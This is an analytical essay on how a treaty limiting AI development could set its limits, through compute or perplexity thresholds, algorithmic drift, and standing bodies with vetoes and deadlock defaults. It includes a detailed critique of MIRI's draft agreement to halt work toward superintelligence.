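# Fixed limits or case-by-case rulings in a treaty on AI development

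## What a treaty limiting AI development has to define

Under an international treaty limiting AI development, states would forbid the training of the most capable AI models or allow it only under supervision. The usual aim is to stop anyone from building a system too powerful to control before researchers know how to make one safe. Drafters have to define what the treaty forbids, and there are roughly two ways to do it. They can write a numerical limit into the text, so that anyone who can do the arithmetic can tell whether a project exceeds it. Or they can state a purpose, such as "no development of dangerously capable systems", and set up a permanent commission to decide individual cases. A treaty can also combine the two by setting a number and giving a commission the power to change it. Negotiators have faced much the same choice over warships, missile defences, chemical weapons and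 ozone-depleting gases.

For AI, the number is usually an amount of training compute.

### Training compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numerical values called parameters. Training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts its data well, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore occupy about 5,300 such chips for a week, or longer in practice,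 because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

Most of this arithmetic has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for answers that score well.

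Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, that connect pretraining compute to "loss", the error in a model's predictions. Loss falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters increase, but what people can do with the model improves less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whose performance on simple arithmetic stayed near zero in the smaller versions and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A drafter who picks a compute limit is therefore picking a point on a well-studied curve, but the curve shows prediction error, and the worry is about what people can do with the model.

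### Why count operations at all

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has drafted an example treaty banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, acknowledges in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it would be better to limit dangerous capabilities directly. However, developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain. They can calculate how much compute a training run will use from the plan, before training begins.

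Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without needing to see the model's design. Using more compute costs more money, so a high enough limit won't affect students and small firms. Heim and Koessler add that the measure is fairly hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the limit generally ends up with a weaker model.

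Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter, which brings a model to a regulator's attention so that tests can determine what happens next. They say that compute alone should generally not determine which precautions a developer must take. A regulator can set such a filter low, because a harmless model that exceeds it is only delayed some weeks by paperwork and testing. If a treaty bans models above the threshold, setting it low still reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model, but it also prevents harmless ones from being built. MIRI accepts that loss. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake.

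In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Perplexity reveals an efficient training run as readily as a large one. His counterpart at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, identified a gap in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which notes that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning at all (Kaplan, 2026). Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model which never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but honest ambiguities would be harder to resolve, such as when a company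 changes how it splits text into units or trains for something other than next-word prediction. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates. A perplexity limit would therefore be better targeted than a limit on the size of training runs, but it would require an adjudicator sooner.

### What the count leaves out

Fine-tuning and other post-training produce large gains in capability for little compute. Heim and Koessler, drawing on earlier studies, put the gain at up to the equivalent of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They concluded that regulators should count only pretraining, because the extra operations hardly change the total, no scaling law covers them, and downstream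 developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. This is reasonable for a threshold that selects models for closer scrutiny, but it seems to leave a loophole in a prohibition, since a developer could keep pretraining under the limit and then improve the model with post-training that isn't counted.

Later evidence has made the loophole look wider. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared two OpenAI models in an essay written with policy staff from Google DeepMind. GPT-4o answered 48% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. Its probable descendant o1-high, which had added reasoning training and more thinking time, answered 77%. On difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that using the same compute for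 more pretraining would have made almost no difference. OpenAI's loss figures are consistent with this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the same data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

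Adding post-training compute to the total helps, but only partly. The sum treats every operation alike, and these operations plainly are not alike.

A treaty that limits training compute also has to define which compute counts when a model is distilled. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the original training compute. Developers use compute to train the teacher, generate its outputs, and train the student. Epoch AI found that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. However, the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn.

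Distillation is also hard to define. In the strict sense, a student model is trained to imitate the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each possible next word. A developer can get a similar effect by training the student on ordinary text the teacher has written. Generating such synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to build practice environments with tasks and marking schemes. A treaty clause that covers only one of these methods would leave the others unrestricted, but covering "any use of another model's outputs" would restrict much ordinary AI development, including the use of a model to filter out bad data.

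Inference scaling means using more computing power to run a finished model, with no further training. Developers can often get better answers this way, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. Tools such as web search and a programming environment help too. It is hard to say how much of recent progress this explains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived, but more inference computing, heavier reinforcement learning and the reasoning itself arrived within the same few months. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which comes from a test that allows only five attempts and no external tools. This is weak evidence that inference scaling and tools contributed to the speedup.

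A treaty could also limit inference compute, but drafters would need to set the limit per task and define what counts as a task. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that a popular model's inference compute, summed over all its users, can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A limit on the total would therefore restrict a widely used homework helper before it restricted a small group running one model intensively on one problem.

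### How a fixed number drifts

Even if drafters settle all of this and write a compute cap into the treaty, the cap becomes less effective over time because better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap *C* achieves what a run using *C* × *g*^*t* would have achieved when the parties signed. The cap allows the equivalent of ten times the original limit once *g*^*t* = 10, which happens after log 10 / log *g* years. The standard historical figure, which MIRI takes from work by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is a threefold fall each year, which gives 2.1 years.

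Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, is worth about one standard deviation of human performance on exams, with wide error bars. As methods improve, a fixed limit on compute could therefore allow noticeably more capable models every two years.

Newer estimates of the rate are mostly higher, but they vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the yearly fall at roughly 16- to 60-fold. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with the least compute so far, fits a line through them over time, and then averages the slopes using subjective weights. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the individual results range from 1.154 to more than 19,000, and into the billions and beyond if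 the model Grok 4 is included. An average of such numbers deserves little trust. The estimate still measures the right quantity for a treaty, which is how little compute followers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached, because developers working under a cap set below the frontier would all be followers.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a cap admits ten times the original limit |
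|---|---|---|
| *The Role of Compute Thresholds* (halving every nine months) | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, as cited by MIRI | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, upper figure | 60-fold | 7 months |

One experiment suggests slower change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public recipes and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew a little under twofold a year. But their runs went up to only 10^19 FLOP, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little in small runs and a lot in large ones. The rate of drift may therefore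 depend on the size of the run. On these figures, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms but not on data would have missed the larger source of drift.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation group METR, analysed 13 OpenAI models. Loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. These rates cannot go into the formula above, because loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they use it better. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the acceleration mainly reflects OpenAI catching up after two years of failing to scale up its pretraining. Broader capability indices do not show the same acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring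 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Whatever the cause, the METR data are a reason to distrust any smooth yearly rate.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with about 10^27 FLOP while arguing that a regulatory threshold at 10^25 would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both statements may be true, since "most" leaves room for a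 few much larger models. But people were arguing about where to set a threshold without knowing the training compute of many models to within a factor of ten. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong post, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply makes the fair point that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

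A treaty could slow the weakening of its compute limit by restricting research into better methods, as MIRI's draft would. Without such restrictions, Larsen and colleagues warn, unused improvements accumulate while the limit holds, and a developer who breaks it can advance quickly. They make this point about perplexity limits, but it also applies to compute limits. The alternative is to keep lowering the limit. At the threefold annual rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years to remain equally strict. If every change needs a treaty amendment that each party ratifies, and ratification takes two years, each new limit will be nine times too high when it takes effect.

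Sometimes a threshold should be raised rather than lowered. Heim and Koessler list several reasons, for instance if models above it prove to be safe. Epoch AI notes that periodic updates would be enough if only pretraining methods were improving, but other methods are improving too. When developers shift their effort to reinforcement learning or distillation, somebody has to revise what the threshold measures, which takes more judgement than changing the number.

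### Rules, standards and who decides

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow defines the difference by timing. With a rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour, lawmakers settle what the law permits before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, they leave part of that work to whoever judges the case afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to do the research in advance, but it is easier to apply. Under a standard, every driver has to guess what "excessive" means and every court has to work it out. Rules therefore suit frequent and similar conduct, because drafting done once serves thousands of cases, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

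Small and medium-sized training runs are numerous and fairly similar, so a bright line (a limit precise enough that applying it takes little judgement) saves everyone trouble. Runs near the frontier are few, expensive and often new in kind, which favours discretion (the power to decide a case by judgement within some stated purpose). Drift also complicates Kaplow's cost comparison. The research behind a speed limit lasts for decades, but the research behind a compute cap may need repeating every year, which would remove part of the rule's cost advantage.

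Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law, since a rule can be very detailed. Critics who say that a FLOP limit catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones are partly objecting to the limit's simplicity. Drafters could answer that part of the objection with a more detailed limit that weights post-training or counts a share of the teacher model's compute. Some American bills and laws have tried similar approaches.

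None of this settles who applies the text. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), an article by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and three co-authors on how international agreements vary, separates that question from how precise the text is. Precision is how clearly an agreement defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to third parties to interpret and apply the agreement, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The third dimension, obligation, is how far the agreement binds. An agreement can have much or little of each. The table combines the article's examples with invented AI clauses.

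| | Little delegation | Much delegation |
|---|---|---|
| **High precision** | "No run above 10^24 FLOP", and each state polices itself. Their example: US–Soviet arms control treaties | The same limit, with a commission that measures runs and can change the number. Their example: the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property |
| **Low precision** | "No dangerously capable AI", and each state decides what that means. Their example: the Vienna convention on the ozone layer | The same phrase, with a commission that decides what it means. Their example: the European Economic Community's competition rules |

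The top right of this table deserves at least as much attention as the top left (numbers) and the bottom right (judges), which people often treat as the only choices. In the top right, a standing body, meaning a permanent commission, council or agency, maintains a precise number and can alter it by adjustment, a change that takes effect without the parties ratifying an amendment.

Any such body can fail to agree, so the treaty also needs a deadlock default, a rule for what happens when it does. This rule can matter more than the number chosen for the cap. If the old cap stands during a deadlock, a party that wants looser limits can block every decision and wait for drift to loosen the cap in practice. If the cap tightens automatically unless the body votes otherwise, deadlock favors parties that want strict limits. With a vague standard, the drafters need to specify whether a project goes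 ahead or waits when the body deadlocks over it. If they don't, the developer will probably decide.

### A sample project

An invented project makes these choices easier to compare. A developer carries out three pieces of work after a treaty has come into force.

| Step | What the developer does | New training compute | Earlier compute behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fine-tunes an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download, that predates the treaty | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP (the open model) |
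| B | Trains a student on the outputs of a stronger teacher | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the teacher) |
| C | Runs the student with 100 times the usual inference compute | None | As in step B |

The open model in step A is about the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose training compute MIRI estimates at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning adds a little over 2% to that. By Heim and Koessler's chip arithmetic, the fine-tuning would take about 475 A100s running at full speed for a week, and training the student in step B would take about 4,200. The student's own training uses less than a five-hundredth of the compute used to train the teacher.

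The project's total compute depends on what is counted. The new training alone uses 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Including the open model brings the total to about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and including the teacher as well brings it to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, plus the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. Step C changes none of these totals and leaves the student's parameters unchanged, though it may make the student's answers much better.

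## The MIRI draft agreement: numbers in the text and a body that can change them

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts precise compute limits in the text and sets up a body that can change them. It has fifteen articles with commentary by the drafters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version under the same title in the proceedings of an AI safety conference. The treaty would halt work toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the halt could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states would join later.

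### The three limits

The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Compute used in the run | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Train freely, without telling anyone |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Train after declaring the run and getting approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Nothing, unless the run falls under a carve-out |

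The 10^24 cap is below the compute used for some near-frontier models of 2025, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. The drafters expected models of that size to be harmless with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They acknowledge that they would be betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts.

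MIRI also assumed that the agreement would start one to two years after it wrote the draft, so its cap is a bet about the methods of 2026 or 2027. At the threefold yearly improvement MIRI used, a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 achieves what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. At the faster rates MIRI later estimated, the same run achieves what took between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, as its co-founder said, the cap is within a factor of a hundred of the compute used to train some frontier models. Negotiators starting today would have good reason to propose a lower cap.

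How far the commission should lower the cap depends on what the cap is for. Someone worried about job losses might want to stop anyone from ever training a model more capable than existing ones, which would require lowering the cap with every gain in efficiency. MIRI is mainly concerned about superintelligence. It hopes that superintelligence is some way above today's best models, but because it doesn't know how far, it recommends staying below the frontier. Both aims lead to the same number at the start, but they could lead to different decisions once the commission has to judge whether a new efficiency gain matters.

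The drafters explain the limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training as a rule about models that already exist. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had publicly released the parameters of many of them. A treaty can't recall those files, but it can stop people from modifying the models heavily. However, the drafters' definition of post-training covers any training after a model's pretraining, so the limit also caps reinforcement learning on a small new model that complied with every rule during pretraining.

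The lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to keep ordinary users out of the system. Models trained at this scale have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Monitors can also test models trained just above it to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces.

All three limits depend on a fourth number. States must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit works because a small cluster takes a long time to do a large amount of arithmetic. An H100 has a rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The drafters assume 8-bit training at half the rated speed, so the two factors cancel, and 16 chips perform about

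16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.

At that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 730 days. MIRI calls the longer run unprecedentedly long and hopes somebody would notice it. MIRI doesn't give a time for the post-training limit, but the same calculation gives 73 days. An undeclared cluster of legal size could therefore break the post-training ban in that time, if the model fits in the chips' memory. This seems to be the weakest link between the compute limits and the hardware limit. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It considered higher limits because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to spot than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but it gave this argument little weight.

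The draft counts the operations a run performs or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower the count by using less precise arithmetic.

### Where the draft relies on judgement

Compute alone determines the outcome only below 10^22 FLOP. Above that, somebody has to make a decision, and the draft creates two bodies to do so. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, a permanent staff under a Director-General, does the daily work. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them.

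A government must declare a training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve it in writing, at the training facility. Either side may refuse or ask for changes. The draft requires them to check that the developer uses only permitted techniques, but it sets no other test for refusal and no deadline. Once training starts, the Technical Body can pause it if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which is a standard in Kaplow's sense.

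The Technical Body maintains a whitelist of permitted techniques. Under MIRI's idea, developers could use algorithms that predate the agreement, and a newer algorithm in someone's code would be evidence of illegal research. The list is precise on any given day, but keeping it up to date will take a lot of judgement. For example, someone will have to decide whether a faster version of a permitted method is still the same method.

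The Technical Body may also permit runs above the 10^24 cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe, subject to a veto by either Council member. The draft sets no upper limit on the size of these runs. This is sensible for a model that only reads X-rays, but it also means that the cap, the clearest limit in the agreement, is legally a strong default to which the Technical Body can make exceptions.

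The ban on research is the most loosely worded part of the draft. It restricts work that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to build it, along with work on better AI chips and on methods for getting around the compute limits. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is still allowed if it doesn't advance general capabilities. A division of the Technical Body decides what these words mean, sorts restricted research into "controlled" and "prohibited", and can change both boundaries. The precedent is American nuclear secrecy law, under which information about atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless officials decide otherwise.

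Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the agreement, that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. One of the drafters has since conceded that the team has no good answers yet about the details of this article. In practice, a committee would decide which AI research is too dangerous, and states would then ban it. The drafters probably could not have avoided this, because nobody can list in advance the discoveries that would make training cheaper.

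Finally, the draft creates a legal presumption that any project exceeding the limits without authorisation aims at superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test a planned training run against that definition in time, so the presumption relies on the numerical limits instead.

The draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the Council reviews them afterwards. But the draft would treat a state that secretly trains a weather model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP as trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity, and it includes no procedure for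 proving otherwise. Because MIRI calls its compute limit a guess, exceeding it probably shouldn't expose a state to these actions without such a procedure.

### Changing a number

Under the draft, the Technical Body proposes changes to definitions and limits through its Director-General. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the 16-chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lasts thirty days and then needs approval from the Council, where each member has a veto. MIRI's *Summary* presents this process as a way to keep pace with developments in AI.

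The text is less clear about ordinary changes. In one article the Technical Body "proposes" them, which suggests that the Council has to adopt them by consensus. In two others the Technical Body may make them itself, subject to a veto. If both governments are paying attention, the result is the same either way, because either can object. But if one government doesn't respond, perhaps because it is between administrations or is boycotting meetings, its silence blocks the change on the first reading and allows it on the second.

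The emergency procedure also has gaps. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, and the draft does not exempt emergency decisions during the first thirty days. A member could therefore argue that it may cancel an emergency limit on the day the Director-General announces it. The draft also has no rule on whether the Director-General may reissue the same limit on day 31. Lawyers could easily fix both gaps, but they are in clauses that everyone would read closely in a crisis.

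To amend an article, the Council circulates the amendment and its reasons to all parties, and the amendment takes effect when the Council reaches consensus. Other parties may only recommend changes. The drafters write that technical details can change much more easily and quickly. That is true for the first thirty days, but after that a new number and a new article both require the same two governments to agree, so the gap between an adjustment and an amendment is much smaller than in most treaties.

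A party that suspects another of cheating notifies that party, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days. The shorter deadlines are meant to produce an answer before anyone resorts to Protective Actions. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the complaining party, that party can go to the Council, which has no deadline.

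The draft agreement's Council decides by consensus, and no clause makes an accused member step aside. China could therefore block a finding that it had cheated, and the United States could block a surprise inspection of an American site, because that also needs consensus.

### When the two governments disagree

The effect of a deadlock depends on which decision is at issue.

| Decision | Who takes it | If the United States and China disagree |
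|---|---|---|
| Approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | The run doesn't start |
| Adding a technique to the whitelist | Technical Body, subject to veto | The technique stays off the list |
| Granting a carve-out above 10^24 FLOP | Technical Body, subject to veto | The run stays illegal |
| Raising a limit | Technical Body, subject to veto | The old limit stands |
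| Lowering a limit in an emergency | Director-General, for thirty days | The old limit returns |
| Finding that a state cheated | Executive Council | No finding, but any party may take Protective Actions |

In the first four rows, disagreement leaves AI development restricted. The drafters describe this as a strength. Governments under pressure from their own companies might want to relax the limits, but under the consensus rule, one cautious government can block the change.

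The fifth row works the other way. Suppose the monitors find that a new training method delivers ten times as much capability for the same compute, and the Director-General lowers the cap to 10^23 FLOP. One government has a large run planned and refuses to approve the change. After thirty days the cap returns to 10^24, which now allows what 10^25 used to, although nobody has voted to relax it. A sudden jump like this is plausible, since the drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold on its own.

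The drafters' main answer is the research ban, which should stop new methods from appearing. The whitelist supports it. If an illegal discovery leaks out, developers can't use it in a declared run unless both governments allow it, so declared runs near the cap would use old methods for as long as the deadlock lasts. The approval rule also helps, although the drafters don't make this argument. A government that failed to get a cap of 10^23 could tell its inspectors to refuse every run above that. The other government would probably retaliate by refusing runs, and the working limit might fall towards 10^22. For declared runs, the stricter government therefore more or less sets the cap, regardless of the number in the text.

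None of this protects the lowest limit, because runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval and don't have to use the whitelist, so neither government can tighten the rules for them by refusing to sign. If methods kept improving threefold a year, an unmonitored run would match a run at the cap using the original methods after about four years. At MIRI's highest estimate of the rate of improvement, it would take little more than one year. Only a lower limit would help, probably along with a lower chip limit, and either government could veto both changes. Deadlock is therefore a more serious problem at 10^22 FLOP than at the cap.

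So a lot depends on whether the research ban works. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview them, keep track of their jobs and reward whistleblowers. It admits that a handful of people working with ordinary computers might escape notice. It also warns that the ban would be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research became widespread, which is a more pressing worry now than when MIRI wrote the draft. The same vetoes apply to decisions about which research is restricted, so if the two governments disagree about whether a new line of work is dangerous, they could be unable to change either the numerical limit or the ban that protects it.

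Drafters could reverse the default, so that an emergency limit stays in force until both governments agree to lift it. That would deal with drift, but it would also give the Director-General great power over a large industry, and a government that distrusted the Director-General could not undo a bad decision alone. MIRI similarly argues for keeping the vetoes because overzealous officials might otherwise impose misguided restrictions for little benefit. The draft contains no compromise between these defaults, but one might apply the reversed default only below 10^24 FLOP and only for a year or so.

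The case in the last row of the table is the most worrying. When the Council can't agree whether someone cheated, each state has to rely on its own intelligence and judgement about what response is proportionate. The drafters reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that it is better to write down the conditions for doing so. That may be right, but it means that a state's military command could have the final say on how the 10^24 limit is interpreted.

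### The earlier version

The drafters had previously proposed a very different body with the same numbers. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency with a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and members elected from around the world would fill the other ten.

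| | Book website version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members | Initially the United States and China |
| Keeping an emergency limit after thirty days | Majority vote | Both must agree |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Thirty days without a reply counts as approval | Inspectors from both countries must sign |
| Carve-outs above the cap | Two-thirds of the council | Technical Body, subject to veto |
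| Whitelist of techniques | None | Yes |
| Amending the articles | No party may object | Council consensus |

Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, the council would look for consensus on a new limit for 24 hours and then vote. Ten members make a quorum and a majority of those voting is enough, so six states could lower the global cap over the objections of both the United States and China. That would solve the deadlock problem, but it is very hard to imagine either country signing such an agreement. The commentary concedes that states might not trust an agency with so much authority, and it suggests a narrower deal between the two leading powers as an alternative.

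Scher and colleagues argue that the later design reflects geopolitical reality and is more flexible because there are fewer parties to consult. The first point is convincing, but the second is true only while the two governments get along. If they quarrel, either can veto a decision, whereas a body of fifteen members with majority voting could still act.

The approval rule changed just as much. In the earlier version, a training run could go ahead after thirty days if the agency had not ruled on it, though the agency could extend the period as often as it liked by giving notice. In the later version, no run can go ahead without two signatures. The revision made each AI project easier to block and also made the numerical limits harder to tighten.

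It might have helped to follow the earlier commentary's idea of letting negotiators set a different procedure for each definition, depending on how much it matters and how quickly technology might overtake it. The limits of 10^22 FLOP and 16 chips would be good candidates for a faster procedure than the rest. In a note to *Article II* of that version, the drafters describe the 16-chip limit as twice the number described in the book as clearly safe.

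### Objections to the numbers

A reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds pointed out that 10^24 FLOP is far below the thresholds in existing law, which are 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California. Those thresholds trigger extra duties, whereas MIRI's triggers a ban. The reader warned that the proposal might meet pushback for this reason, but thought that regulators' recent backtracking could instead lead people to want a stricter halt. The reader also suspected that the existing thresholds had more to do with political feasibility than with safety. One of the drafters agreed that the post's focus on safety was part of what it could contribute. The exchange doesn't resolve the political problem, and a body that can change the numbers might make it worse, because a government that would accept 10^24 today also has to consider how the number might change later.

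Another reader thought that the drafters should start from what governments can enforce. If someone could build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours of work for a single H100, a limit low enough to prevent it would be hopeless to police, so on this view a plan shouldn't depend on one. This is a good objection to relying on adjustment as the remedy for drift. The Technical Body can set any limit it likes, but it can't enable inspectors to find single chips, and the drafters already expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be difficult to locate. Somewhere below the present limits, lowering the number further has no effect. MIRI would probably answer that this is why it wants to restrict research and to start soon. Scher and colleagues claim only that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today".

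Some people who also want AI development to slow down object to the research ban for a different reason. They think safety research goes faster when researchers can study more capable models, and that a long ban would hold it back. Under the draft, safety researchers could apply for a carve-out. Whether this meets the objection depends on how readily the Director-General and the two governments would grant carve-outs, which can't be predicted from the text.

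### The sample project under the draft

In step A, a developer uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an open model that predates the treaty. Any training of such a model counts as post-training, so the project is just under the limit of 10^23 FLOP. The 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the original model don't count toward that limit. The developer still needs both inspectors' approval and has to use permitted techniques. It could also do the training without asking for approval, using 16 H100s for about 66 days.

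The draft has no clause that adds up successive runs. Each limit applies to "a training run", so a developer who fine-tunes the same model three times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, stays under the 10^23 limit. Inspectors would see the application for the second run and could refuse it, but runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no application. The ban on research into ways of evading the limits might cover a new method for dividing a large run into small ones, but it's doubtful that it covers simply starting another run.

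Step B trains a student with 8 × 10^23 FLOP on a teacher's outputs. Whether this is allowed depends on the student's starting point, which the earlier description left open. If the developer trains the student from scratch, the run counts as pretraining, which has a limit of 10^24, and may go ahead with approval. If the developer starts from an existing model, such as the one from step A, the same run counts as post-training and uses eight times the limit. Distillation works from either starting point. A developer would have a strong reason to call the run pretraining, and the inspectors would have to decide whether it was.

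The teacher's compute doesn't count toward the student's total. The draft counts operations that set an AI's parameters, and the teacher's 5 × 10^26 FLOP set the teacher's parameters in a different run. Generating the outputs doesn't count either, because it changes no parameters. Under the numerical limits alone, a small student of a very powerful teacher is the same as any other small model. The discretionary parts of the draft could still cover it. Inspectors receive the training data and would see where it came from, and the Technical Body could leave distillation off the whitelist or allow it only with weaker teachers. The draft doesn't mention distillation by name, so the first ruling on it would set the policy.

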